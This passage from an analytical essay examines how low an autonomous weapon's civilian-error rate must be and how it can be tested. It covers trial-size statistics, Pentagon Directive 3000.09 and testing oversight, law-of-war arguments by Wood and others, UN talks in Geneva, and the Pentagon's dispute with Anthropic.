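If a weapon's true mistaken-engagement rate is *f*, the chance that it spares all of *n* protected contacts is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, provided that the trials are independent. After a clean trial, testers can ask how high *f* could be before a clean record became less than 5% likely. That value is the 95% upper bound on the rate:

- Upper bound ≈ 3/*n*

Sixty trials without a mistake therefore support the claim that the error rate is below 5%, and 3,000 support the claim that it is below 1 in 1,000. If the weapon makes one mistake, testers need about 4,700 trials to support the 1 in 1,000 claim, and if it makes two, they need about 6,300.

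Requiring a clean record can also fail good weapons. A weapon with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the claimed limit of 1 in 1,000, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a mistake. To have an 80% chance, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 13,000. A developer who wants to prove a rate below 1 in 1,000 has to build a weapon that is much better than that or run a longer trial that allows a few mistakes.

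### Comparing a machine with soldiers

A clean trial shows that a rate is low, but not that it is lower than a soldier's. Since nobody knows the human rate in war, testers have to measure soldiers in the same trial. If the human's rate is *f*ₕ and the machine's is *f*ₘ, each side has to face roughly this many protected contacts:

- *n* ≈ 7.85 × [*f*ₕ(1 − *f*ₕ) + *f*ₘ(1 − *f*ₘ)] / (*f*ₕ − *f*ₘ)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventions. The test should have only a 5% chance of finding a difference if the two shooters are equal (two-sided significance), and an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the machine is better by the stated amount (power).

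| Human's rate | Machine's rate | Protected contacts per side |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 6,700 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 900 |
| 5% | 1% | 280 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

In three of these rows the machine's error rate is half the human's, yet the trial grows from 900 contacts to 47,000. Each of those trials needs about the same number of mistakes to show the difference, roughly 46 by the humans and 23 by the machine. When mistakes are ten times rarer, testers therefore have to stage about ten times as many contacts. An army that compares its machine with careful specialists, who make fewer mistakes than average soldiers, needs a larger trial as well as a better machine.

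Requiring a clear margin also increases the amount of testing needed. It takes about 280 contacts per side to show that a machine with a 1% error rate beats a human with a 5% rate, and about 760 per side to show that the machine makes at most half as many mistakes as the human.

These figures cover only one kind of error. In the running example, the machine at a threshold of 1.9 has a lower rate of mistaken engagements than the human (2.9% against 5%) and a higher hit rate (73% against 64%). To prove both advantages, the machine and the human must each face about 1,300 protected contacts and more than 400 lawful targets. Even then, each test has only an 80% chance of succeeding, so the chance that both succeed is about 64%.

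Testers can reduce the number of contacts they need by showing the soldiers and the machine the same ones. If the machine had an error rate of 2.5% and the humans 5%, and the machine made mistakes only where the humans also did, about 310 shared contacts would be enough instead of 900. If their errors are unrelated, sharing contacts barely reduces the number. Research on image recognition suggests that people's and programs' errors overlap only partly.

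### What a field trial leaves out

A rich army can afford a few thousand test encounters, but making them resemble war is harder. Testers can't let an armed machine loose among real civilians to see whom it shoots, so they use actors, dummies or recordings. Actors know they are safe, and may not run, freeze or hide as frightened people do. Dummies have no gait, and no body heat unless someone heats them. An error rate of 2.5% measured on actors may therefore not hold for real civilians.

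An army could get more realistic data by running the software without a weapon at a real checkpoint and comparing its judgements with the soldiers'. In a peaceful town, it might record thousands of contacts with protected people in days. But people there don't behave like people under fire, and the trial could not measure the hit rate without fighters present.

Random trials estimate how often the weapon fails by chance, but an enemy will search for a way to make it fail and then repeat it. A trick that appeared in none of 3,000 trials could appear throughout the next battle. Hiring people to attack the system is a good way to find weaknesses, but it does not produce an error rate because nobody knows how often a real enemy would think of the same tricks.

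Software updates also make old test results less useful, because retraining a system to recognise a new vehicle can change how it classifies other things. If testers can stage 100 contacts a day, 3,000 trials take a month, but engineers in Ukraine sometimes update systems within a week. Replaying old recordings to each new version is fast and can reveal abilities the software has lost, though it reveals less if engineers have tuned the software to those recordings.

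Finally, the formulas assume independent trials, and a fault that affects many trials at once breaks that assumption. Suppose smoke from burning crops makes a weapon attack everyone it encounters, and such smoke occurs on one day in 300. Averaged over time, the weapon attacks at least 1 in 300 protected contacts, more than three times the rate of 1 in 1,000 that the testers wanted to rule out. A trial with 100 contacts a day for 30 days has a 90% chance of missing the fault. Staging 1,000 contacts a day would not help, because the trial would still sample only 30 days of weather. Unless the testers thought to test in smoke, they would need 900 days without a wrongful attack, by the rule of three.

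### The comparison with self-driving cars

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

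Companies put the cars on public roads before anyone had that proof, and the evidence came from driving them there. Waymo, the largest American operator, reported that by September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That was still too few miles to compare deaths, since at RAND's rate human drivers would have caused only one or two. Serious injuries are more common, so a clear difference emerged after fewer miles.

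Self-driving cars can be compared with human drivers because a car's computer logs every mile, including the harmless ones, while police and insurers record what human drivers do on the same streets. War yields no comparable record, since combat records leave out the civilians whom soldiers considered and spared. Enemies also try to deceive weapons, a problem cars don't face in traffic. And testing weapons the way cars were tested would be hard to defend, because an army would have to use an unproven weapon in towns, endangering the civilians the evidence is supposed to protect.

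### Cummings on certification

Mary Cummings, the former navy pilot, also compares weapons with driverless cars. She argues in Technology and Society that the demand for "meaningful human control" over weapons is too vague, and that a person who has seconds to decide on poor information has little control. She proposes two layers of "meaningful human certification" instead. At the strategic layer, people certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. At the design layer, they certify that the weapon is more likely than a human to identify and engage such a target successfully.

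Cummings thinks existing weapons like the Tomahawk cruise missile already pass for fixed targets on good maps, such as bridges. Under Cummings's proposal, weapons that attack moving or newly appearing targets would have to be "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances" at identifying the target, reacting to events and following the rules for opening fire. Manufacturers and the armed forces that buy the weapons would have to prove this, and show that the weapons are protected against hacking, through objective and rigorous tests to international standards that don't yet exist. Manufacturers would also lose their legal protection against claims for battlefield accidents.

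Cummings believes that if a weapon met this standard, there would be an obligation to use it. The obligation could apply only to the tasks and conditions for which the weapon had been tested and certified.

"Significantly better" needs a more exact definition before anyone can test for it. If it means only statistically significant, a machine with an error rate of 4.9% could pass against a human rate of 5% in a trial with 740,000 protected contacts per side. Cummings presumably wants a difference that matters to civilians, so somebody has to choose the margin in advance.

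In 2019 Cummings doubted that any weapon could pass soon, partly because image-recognition software failed on familiar things in odd positions, such as a school bus on its side. Such software has improved greatly since. Cummings also worried that engineers did not know how to predict which unfamiliar scenes would cause mistakes. That concern remains more relevant, because better average performance makes mistakes rarer without helping testers find the remaining ones.

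### Who has to prove what

Small trials often leave the question open. Suppose soldiers and a machine each face 300 protected contacts, and the soldiers attack 15 while the machine attacks 8. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in error rates runs from about five percentage points in the machine's favour to nearly one point against it. The trial therefore can't establish whether the machine is better or worse than the soldiers, and the decision depends on whether the army has to prove that it is better or critics have to prove that it is worse.

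In *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, the philosopher Zając (2024) assigns part of the burden of proof to opponents of a ban, who have to show that the weapons can comply with the law of war, because compliance is not negotiable. The burden is heavy for a specific design, which has to pass rigorous tests that realistically copy its intended surroundings and use. Zając suspects that many machine-learning designs will fail these tests, and expects armies and manufacturers to respond by pressing for easier ones.

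It takes little evidence, however, to refute people who claim to know without testing that no autonomous weapon could ever comply, since one counterexample is enough. Zając offers uncrewed fighter aircraft that attack only inside airspace closed to civilian traffic, where aircrew in long-range combat have no practical way to surrender except by bailing out. This example refutes the universal claim, but it is not evidence that a weapon could work in a town. Even in closed airspace, the machine would have to recognise friendly aircraft, which the Patriot batteries in Iraq twice failed to do.

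On every other ground, Zając puts the burden on supporters of a ban. Governments have a duty to protect their citizens, and asking Ukraine, Taiwan or South Korea to give up a powerful weapon means asking them to accept danger. The reasons for asking this should rest on values as widely shared as national defence and on criteria that also apply to other weapons. Zając thinks worries about nuclear stability, terrorism and more frequent wars concern the right values but do not yet show that a universal ban is the remedy. Zając finds arguments from human dignity, made by the legal scholar Christof Heyns and others, weaker because they do not identify a duty to enemy soldiers that a machine that complied with the law would violate.

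Supporters of a ban could reply in several ways. The burden Zając places on them depends on the weapons bringing a large military advantage, which Zając assumes but concedes "remains somewhat speculative". An army that has to prove its weapon is accurate could reasonably have to prove that it is useful too. A treaty would also bind rivals, so South Korea would give up less if North Korea gave up the same weapon, though Zając doubts that such governments would obey. And the demand for criteria that fit all weapons is awkward for anyone who objects to a machine choosing whom to kill, since other weapons don't make that choice.

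None of these replies affects the burden on a particular design. Arkin, Cummings and Zając all want proof before anyone uses it.

### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, contains the main American rules. It requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures, including a search for unexpected behaviour. After the initial operational tests, engineers must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. The armed forces must also monitor whether changes in the weapon or its surroundings call for more testing.

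Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces use them, in addition to a legal review. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Some weapons are exempt, such as defences against incoming missiles that an operator supervises. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the rules on testing. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo the review, and Breaking Defense (2023) found it still unclear whether any had.

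The directive doesn't specify a maximum error rate or a number of trials, and it doesn't require a comparison with humans. Tests have to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon minimises failures, and the directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but doesn't set those thresholds. Two weapons with very different records could therefore both pass, depending on what officials accept.

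The directive also requires tests before fielding to show that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon to correct bad behaviour. But each repair creates a version with a shorter test record, and the directive does not specify how much of the old evidence still counts.

### The office that checks the tests

The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees standards for these tests and judges whether weapons on its oversight list have met them. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut staff and drop work the law did not require. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the order cut the office's civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30.

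GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's spending watchdog, shows that the number of posts had partly recovered to 45 by January 2026. The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of them. Remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields. Breaking Defense mentions a gap in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that autonomous weapons are supposed to withstand.

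Many new weapons reach the armed forces by a faster route that skips some of the usual steps. In August 2026 two members of Congress wrote to Hegseth that only 15 of about 110 such projects were on the oversight list in February (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Some of the testing office's staff fear that the armed forces could use this route to avoid tests. Directive 3000.09 requires testing whichever route a weapon takes, but the office may not independently check a weapon that is off the list.

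Outsiders now see less of the results. The watchdog group POGO found that the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website on 30 July 2026, though people who knew the addresses could still open the files in mid-August. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that readers now need a Pentagon access card. An official explained that adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from the reports. A published list of the scenes that confuse a weapon would indeed help an enemy, but a government that keeps error rates secret can't expect the public to believe that a weapon beats a soldier.

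Meanwhile, the Pentagon is speeding up its use of these weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new headquarters for drones and robots is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

Congress may tighten the rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June. The bill would write the directive's review into law, specify testing criteria and make the testing office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work against adaptive adversaries. The Pentagon's budget request this year would cut that office's funds by two thirds.

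The bill would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It could reveal a shared fault early, but it would not give an error rate. Another provision would require weapons to record their target selection. Those records could help to establish an error rate if they included rejected contacts and survived the attack.

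## What standard do the law of war and current policy set?

The law of war sets no numerical limit on how many civilians an autonomous weapon may mistake for fighters. Courts and military lawyers judge the decision to attack, asking whether the attacker aimed at a military objective, took feasible precautions, and expected no more civilian harm than the military advantage could justify. They compare the attacker's conduct with what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time.

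### How the law treats a mistake

The rule about available information goes back to a German general, Lothar Rendulic. In 1944, as his troops retreated through northern Norway, he ordered them to lay waste to the province of Finnmark because he wrongly expected Soviet forces to pursue him. An American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted Rendulic of other crimes but acquitted him on this charge because he had honestly judged the danger based on what he knew. Wood quotes a US Army handbook's version of the Rendulic Rule, under which courts judge commanders on their assessment of the information "reasonably available" to them.

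An attack that hits the wrong target by mistake can therefore be lawful. But a commander who bombs a house without checking who is inside breaks the law by failing to take precautions, even if everyone there turns out to be a fighter.

Error rates still matter as evidence. Once an army knows that its weapon attacks 10% of the civilians it encounters, a commander who sends it into a crowded street can't claim that the civilian deaths were unforeseen. A commander who never asks for the test results has little more legal protection, because a report in the army's own files is reasonably available.

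The rule also means shooters with different views of the battlefield have different duties. Wood compares infantry clearing a trench with the crew of a helicopter overhead. The infantry can hear a wounded man scream and see that he has dropped his rifle, so they must spare him. The helicopter crew may be unable to tell, and the law protects only those who "should be recognized" as out of the fight. Wood applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons, whose distance and sensors limit what they can detect.

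That gives armies an incentive to fit cheaper sensors, since doing so could lower their obligations. The duty to take precautions in choosing weapons weakens this incentive, because a commander with a better-equipped drone available would need a reason to send the worse one. Wood also accepts that a weapon must at least have some means of recognising people who can no longer fight, or be used only on missions where it can't encounter them. Otherwise, a weapon certain to kill every enemy soldier it found would breach the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

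### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers need not compare the weapon with a soldier. They could approve the hypothetical machine with a 10% mistaken-engagement rate for use on a stretch of front that civilians have left, but forbid its use in towns.

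States review their own weapons and do not have to publish the results. Some powerful states, including the United States and Turkey, never joined the Protocol, although the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews. In the transcript of a September 2026 meeting of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ukraine's delegate observes that some states outside the Protocol have effective procedures, while some that joined it have none.

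The delegates at that meeting also disagreed about when a modified weapon needs another review. Mexico shared other states' concerns about the word "substantial", and Britain preferred to require a review after any "material" change, a term that lawyers who review weapons already use. The choice matters for software, because editing one number to lower the invented machine's threshold from 1.9 to 1.28 raises the share of civilians it attacks from 2.9% to 10%. A reviewer who looked only at how much code had changed would miss that increase.

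### Wood's case against a special standard

The law of war places duties on the people who attack, so a weapon's weaknesses restrict where they may use it without making the weapon itself illegal. Critics often argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters. Wood replies that the principle of distinction has never required a weapon to do this, and that a rifle or a shell cannot do it either.

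Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes construction vehicles for tanks. Using it near a building site could be unlawful, while using it in an empty valley would not be. An attack near the building site might still be lawful if destroying the tanks were vital, no weapon better at telling tanks from construction vehicles were available, and the expected harm to civilians were not excessive.

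This part of the argument is strong. The Protocol prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires, but a weapon that works predictably in the valley is not one of them. A ban on every weapon that errs would also cover most existing artillery.

Wood is less convincing about how easy recognition is. Wood says that much of the task in wars between uniformed armies is recognising objects such as tanks and uniforms, and that machines can already do this. Wood counts air defence among the easy cases because military aircraft are faster than airliners and carry equipment that identifies them to friendly forces. But in 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado whose identification equipment had probably lost power.

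Some critics argue that a machine cannot respect surrender because it cannot tell what a soldier intends. Wood replies, citing an ICRC commentary on the Protocol, that soldiers have to express the intention clearly, for example by laying down arms and raising both hands, so a machine only has to recognise the gesture. Wood also cites reports that South Korean sentry systems can recognise several signs of surrender, but those reports describe what the systems are supposed to do and give no failure rates. Wood is right about the rule, but that does not show that a machine can follow it in smoke or at dusk.

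Fighters are harder to identify in civil wars, because they may look like civilians and civilians may carry rifles. Wood proposes holding fire until someone takes a direct part in the fighting, for instance by aiming a weapon at friendly troops. A machine under this restriction would not fire on lookouts, people carrying supplies to fighters, or people planting bombs. In signal detection terms, Wood recommends a strict threshold and accepts many missed targets. The recommendation follows from the rule that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

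Wood still compares machines with humans when discussing uniforms, saying that a machine must identify them competently, or at least about as well as a soldier could in a similar situation. This is a parity standard for one part of the task, although no treaty contains it.

### The headquarters and the drone

The hardest test of Wood's argument is the earlier example of an enemy headquarters in a city. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building, including five to ten civilians such as cleaners. A small armed drone would kill all the soldiers but mistake three to five of the civilians for fighters, and the commander knows this before launching it. Wood also assumes that the headquarters is important enough to make up to 20 civilian deaths proportionate.

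Wood concludes that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too. The obvious objection is that the two weapons kill civilians in legally different ways. The bomb kills a cleaner who is near a military target, and the law permits such incidental harm within limits. The drone selects the cleaner and shoots him, and the law forbids making a civilian the object of an attack.

Wood answers that the only attack is the commander's attack on the headquarters, and that the cleaner's death is incidental to it. At launch, the commander targets the headquarters, a military objective, just as a bomber crew would. Nobody makes a new decision when the drone fires at the cleaner. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence", and Wood argues that only an agent can act. The drone executes a process that the commander started, much as a shell follows its path.

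A comparison with soldiers supports part of this answer. Suppose the commander sends ten soldiers into the building instead, knowing from experience that they will probably shoot a few office workers by mistake. Sending them is not in itself an attack on those workers. But each soldier also has a duty to check a target before firing, and can stand trial for ignoring it. Nobody inside the building has that duty when a drone is sent, so the commander's checks before launch must also make up for the checks soldiers would have made before firing.

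The answer also depends on how broadly the commander defines the target. If it is "the enemy forces in this town", the same reasoning would make any civilian the drone shot in any street incidental to one large attack. The Protocol forbids something similar, which is bombarding clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were a single objective. Lawyers would have to decide whether that rule covers a drone moving from house to house, but the reason for it seems to apply.

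Even on Wood's view, the permitted error rate depends on the mission, because proportionality limits the expected harm from an attack, and that harm depends on how many people the weapon encounters. If the headquarters held ten civilians, a drone could shoot all of them and stay within the limit of 20 deaths. If the same drone had to search a district with 1,000 civilians for the same officers, it would reach the limit by mistakenly shooting 2% of the civilians.

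### The opposing legal views

According to Wood, some scholars and the International Criminal Court would treat even the bomb as a breach of the principle of distinction, because the attacker can destroy the headquarters only by killing the civilians inside. If they are right, a drone is not lawful merely because it does better than the bomb. Wood objects that this view would reward armies for hiding behind hostages. A more direct objection is that the treaty's ban on excessive incidental harm would have little purpose if any expected civilian death made an attack unlawful.

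The ICRC holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful. This raises a different objection, because no person assesses the cleaner before the drone fires. The commander has predicted how many people the drone will misclassify without assessing any of them. Wood would reply that the bomber crew does not assess the cleaner either. But the crew knows what the bomb will hit, while the drone's commander leaves the choice of each victim to the software.

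In 2021, the ICRC recommended new rules prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. The second prohibition would rule out Wood's drone however well it performed. For the remaining weapons, the ICRC recommended limits on the kinds of target and on the area, duration and scale of use. It would also confine them to situations without civilians and require supervision by a person who can intervene in time.

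The first prohibition depends on predictability, which is different from accuracy. A drone that reliably shot four civilians in every such building would be predictable, while one that usually shot none but occasionally shot 50 might not be. The second prohibition doesn't depend on performance. The ICRC asks for a treaty to establish these rules, which suggests that existing law does not clearly contain them. Wood's reading of current law can therefore be correct even if the law should change as the ICRC proposes.

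### Can the law make a better machine compulsory?

Article 57 of the Protocol requires feasible precautions, including in the choice of weapon. Wood therefore concludes that using the bomb on the headquarters would be illegal, because the drone would achieve the same result with fewer deaths. The commander would have to use the drone unless there was a strong reason to save it for another mission.

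The same duty could apply to a choice between a machine and a soldier. With its threshold at 2.145, the invented machine finds 64% of lawful targets and attacks 1.6% of protected contacts. The human finds the same share of lawful targets but attacks 5% of protected contacts. If both were available for the same checkpoint and nothing else differed, a commander would struggle to justify choosing the human. The duty would also cover the choice of threshold, since the machine would attack 10% of protected contacts if left at its original one.

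However, the system also finds 89% of lawful targets at its original setting, and Article 57 does not specify how many missed targets a commander must accept to spare one civilian. Separate treaties on weapons define feasible precautions as those that are practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. That wording allows different ratios of missed targets to civilians spared. The duty is clear mainly when one option is better for civilians and about as good militarily.

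Where the duty does apply, it raises the standard as technology improves. Suppose the drone that shoots four civilians is the least harmful option an army has today, so the army must use it if it attacks the headquarters. If in five years the same army has a drone that would shoot only one civilian, using the old drone for that mission would be unlawful, even though its error rate had not changed.

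This standard can be stricter than human parity, because a machine that outperforms a soldier can still be unlawful if a soldier with a good identification aid would do better. It can also be looser, because a machine that performs worse than a soldier may be lawful where no soldier could get there in time. Wood would accept even weapons with severe limitations for missions whose failure could bring strategic disaster, and compares these missions to the Allied effort to take a bridge across the Rhine intact in 1945.

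The duty is limited as a way of improving weapons because it applies to people who plan or decide on an attack, and governs their choice among the means they have. It does not clearly oblige a government to buy the better drone. Two armies could bomb identical headquarters, and only the one that already had drones would break the law. A government could avoid the stricter standard by not investing in drones, although it would also give up any military advantage they offered.

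### What states have agreed in Geneva

An expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, has spent three years drafting what could become more specific rules. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, set no maximum error rate and did not use the word "reliable". It would have prohibited the use of a weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", tests with realistic simulations, and measures to counter biased data and people's tendency to trust automated systems too much.

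One of the draft's recommendations, that states confine the weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects", was stricter than the law Wood relies on. Read literally, it would exclude a drone sent to shoot people, although the draft did not say whether soldiers counted as military objects.

By 2 September 2026, delegates were debating a paragraph in a later draft that would require the weapons to be predictable and reliable. According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore noted that several states were asking what standard of reliability this meant. Australia wanted to add a qualifier such as "adequately", and Britain wanted "sufficiently". Ukraine, the only one of these states fighting a major war, thought the paragraph was common sense, because any responsible user would want a reliable weapon. Nobody in that exchange proposed a numerical standard or a comparison with soldiers,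 so the paragraph would still have let each state decide how much error was acceptable.

The UN talks dropped the requirement for predictable and reliable operation on their final day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text, removing this requirement and another for humans to review AI-identified targets before an attack. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) confirms that the final report no longer contained references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability or ethical considerations. American diplomats thus helped remove a reliability requirement from an international text, even though the Pentagon's own directive makes an official responsible for minimum reliability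 thresholds.

The group adopted the report by consensus that night. The chair later told a United Nations meeting that the report still requires control and human judgement, and that its measures for reducing risk depend on people being able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects. That requirement could make error rates relevant again, because a commander who does not know how often a weapon attacks civilians can hardly anticipate its effects. But some states read the text narrowly, including Turkey, which says in another United Nations transcript that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing law.

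The next decision fell to the convention's review conference in November. More than 100 states had been pressing for new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting. A clear majority at the conference supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. According to Løvold, at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft was still a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three both were gone.

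States ultimately agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), the expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be legally binding. Any party can block that recommendation. This forum is therefore unlikely to produce a binding limit on error soon, though the states that want one could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without Russia and the United States.

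### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

Without a treaty, national rules matter more. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target, so a commander can exercise that judgement beforehand by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what kinds of target. People who authorise or operate the weapons must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

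This requirement concerns the human role, so a weapon's error rate doesn't determine whether it is met. A very accurate weapon could fail if its commander had no real say in how it was used, and a commander could meet the requirement with a much less accurate weapon by understanding its faults and keeping it away from civilians. The word "appropriate" is as flexible as "reasonable", so officials can treat a missile interceptor differently from a drone that hunts people, but outsiders have little they can check.

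In 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, brought public attention to the question of how reliable autonomous weapons must be. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In a statement that February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the leading AI models were not reliable enough to power such weapons and that using them for this purpose would endanger American troops and civilians. But he also said that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable.

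The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Its spokesperson said it did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but it refused to accept a contract that ruled out using Claude for them. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The two positions differ more on who should decide whether Claude was ready than on whether it was. A promise to use software only lawfully sets no minimum reliability, because the law doesn't set one. It leaves commanders and weapons reviewers, who know the missions, to judge each use. A manufacturer knows more about how its software fails, but refusing to supply it is a crude restriction because it applies equally to an empty sea and a crowded town. Amodei's statement also set no measurable standard, because it didn't give an error rate at which Anthropic would change its mind.

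The courts have ruled on other questions. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the main designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

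## Should the standard be human parity or something stricter?

Neither the law of war nor current policy specifies how a weapon's error rate must compare with a soldier's, so supporters of either parity or a stricter standard have to defend their position on moral grounds. The choice depends heavily on what happens when a machine fails the standard, because the army may then send soldiers who make more mistakes.

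### The case for parity

Suppose soldiers at a country's checkpoints meet 10,000 civilians in a year and mistakenly attack 5% of them, or 500. A machine that finds the same share of fighters would attack 4%, or 400. If the rules require a machine to make at most half as many mistakes as soldiers, the army has to keep using soldiers, who will attack 100 more civilians than the machine would have. Supporters of a stricter standard have to explain why those extra attacks are acceptable.

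The example supports using a machine that is slightly better than soldiers, but not one that is only as good. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a post by the philosopher Erich Riesen on the Blog of the APA, gives a reason to accept a machine that only matches them. Riesen starts from a principle that Bradley Strawser used in 2010 to defend remotely piloted drones: a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to lethal risks that it could avoid without becoming less effective. Drone pilots in Nevada are already out of the enemy's reach, so replacing them with software would save few soldiers' lives. Riesen therefore extends the principle to psychological harm, such as post-traumatic stress, and to "moral risk", the risk of becoming culpable for a wrongful killing. If a machine obeys the law of war as well as the average human-operated weapon,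 using it spares soldiers these harms without making civilians worse off.

Riesen illustrates moral risk with a drone strike that would kill three terrorists and three civilians. A lone commander or a panel of eleven people could decide whether to carry it out, and both are equally likely to decide correctly. Riesen prefers the panel because it spreads the blame for a mistake, and considers one person's heavy guilt worse than many people's light guilt. Autonomous weapons would likewise spread blame among designers, testers and officials. Riesen concedes that a drone pilot who shares responsibility might become careless, but correctly replies that a machine would not. However, the people who test the machine and choose its threshold could also take less care if each expects only a small share of the blame.

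### What the parity argument assumes

The machine at the checkpoints saves 100 civilians only if its attacks replace ones that soldiers would have made. If it also makes additional attacks, it can kill more civilians than the soldiers would have, despite its lower error rate. It could also lead to additional wars, because a government may be more willing to fight when it risks fewer of its own soldiers. Riesen replies that this objection applies to any technology that makes war safer for one side, and that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be worse in this respect. Although the problem is not unique to these weapons, the deaths in an additional war would still count against them.

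The argument also assumes that the only alternative to an autonomous weapon is a soldier without a machine. If the machine would attack 4% of civilians when firing on its own, but a soldier advised by the same software would attack 3%, an army would protect civilians by leaving the decision to fire to the soldier.

A stricter standard might also lead developers to build a better machine. Suppose they would leave the machine's error rate at 4% if the army accepted it today, but would reduce it to 2% within a year if the rules required it. An army that accepts the machine today attacks 800 civilians over two years. An army that waits attacks 700, 500 in the first year with soldiers and 200 in the second with the improved machine. The army could instead accept the machine now and withdraw it after a year unless the rate has fallen to 2%. If that deadline works, the army attacks 600 civilians.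 So the prospect of improvement is a better reason to tighten the standard over time than to keep out a machine that is already better than soldiers.

### A tolerance level for weapons

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, base their standard for autonomous weapons on the engineering idea of a "tolerance level", which is how reliable a system has to be. Setting that level requires weighing the cost of building the system, its value, the harm its failure would do, and who would suffer that harm.

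Their main example is a bridge that has to last 100 years and carry vehicles of up to 5 tons. If a driver takes a 7-ton truck across and the bridge collapses, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if everyone did their job and the bridge collapses in a flood that happens once in 300 years, nobody is to blame, because a stronger bridge would have taken resources that could do more good elsewhere.

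With some products, a single failure does not show whether the product is reliable enough. The malaria drug Mefloquine makes some patients hallucinate. If the acceptable rate is 1 in 1,000, a doctor cannot tell from one hallucinating patient whether the drug exceeds it. Simpson and Müller think the same could be true of weapons. They imagine a standard that permits a robot to attack one civilian for every 100 combatants. If the robot met the standard and everyone used it properly, the civilian deaths would be tragic, but nobody would be to blame. The maker of Mefloquine may still owe compensation to patients the drug harms, and by the same reasoning an army might owe compensation to the families of the civilians killed.

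A limit of one civilian per 100 combatants would be hard to apply, because the ratio depends on what proportion of the people the weapon encounters are civilians. A regulator would have to specify where the army may use the weapon as well as how reliable it must be.

### Who bears the risk

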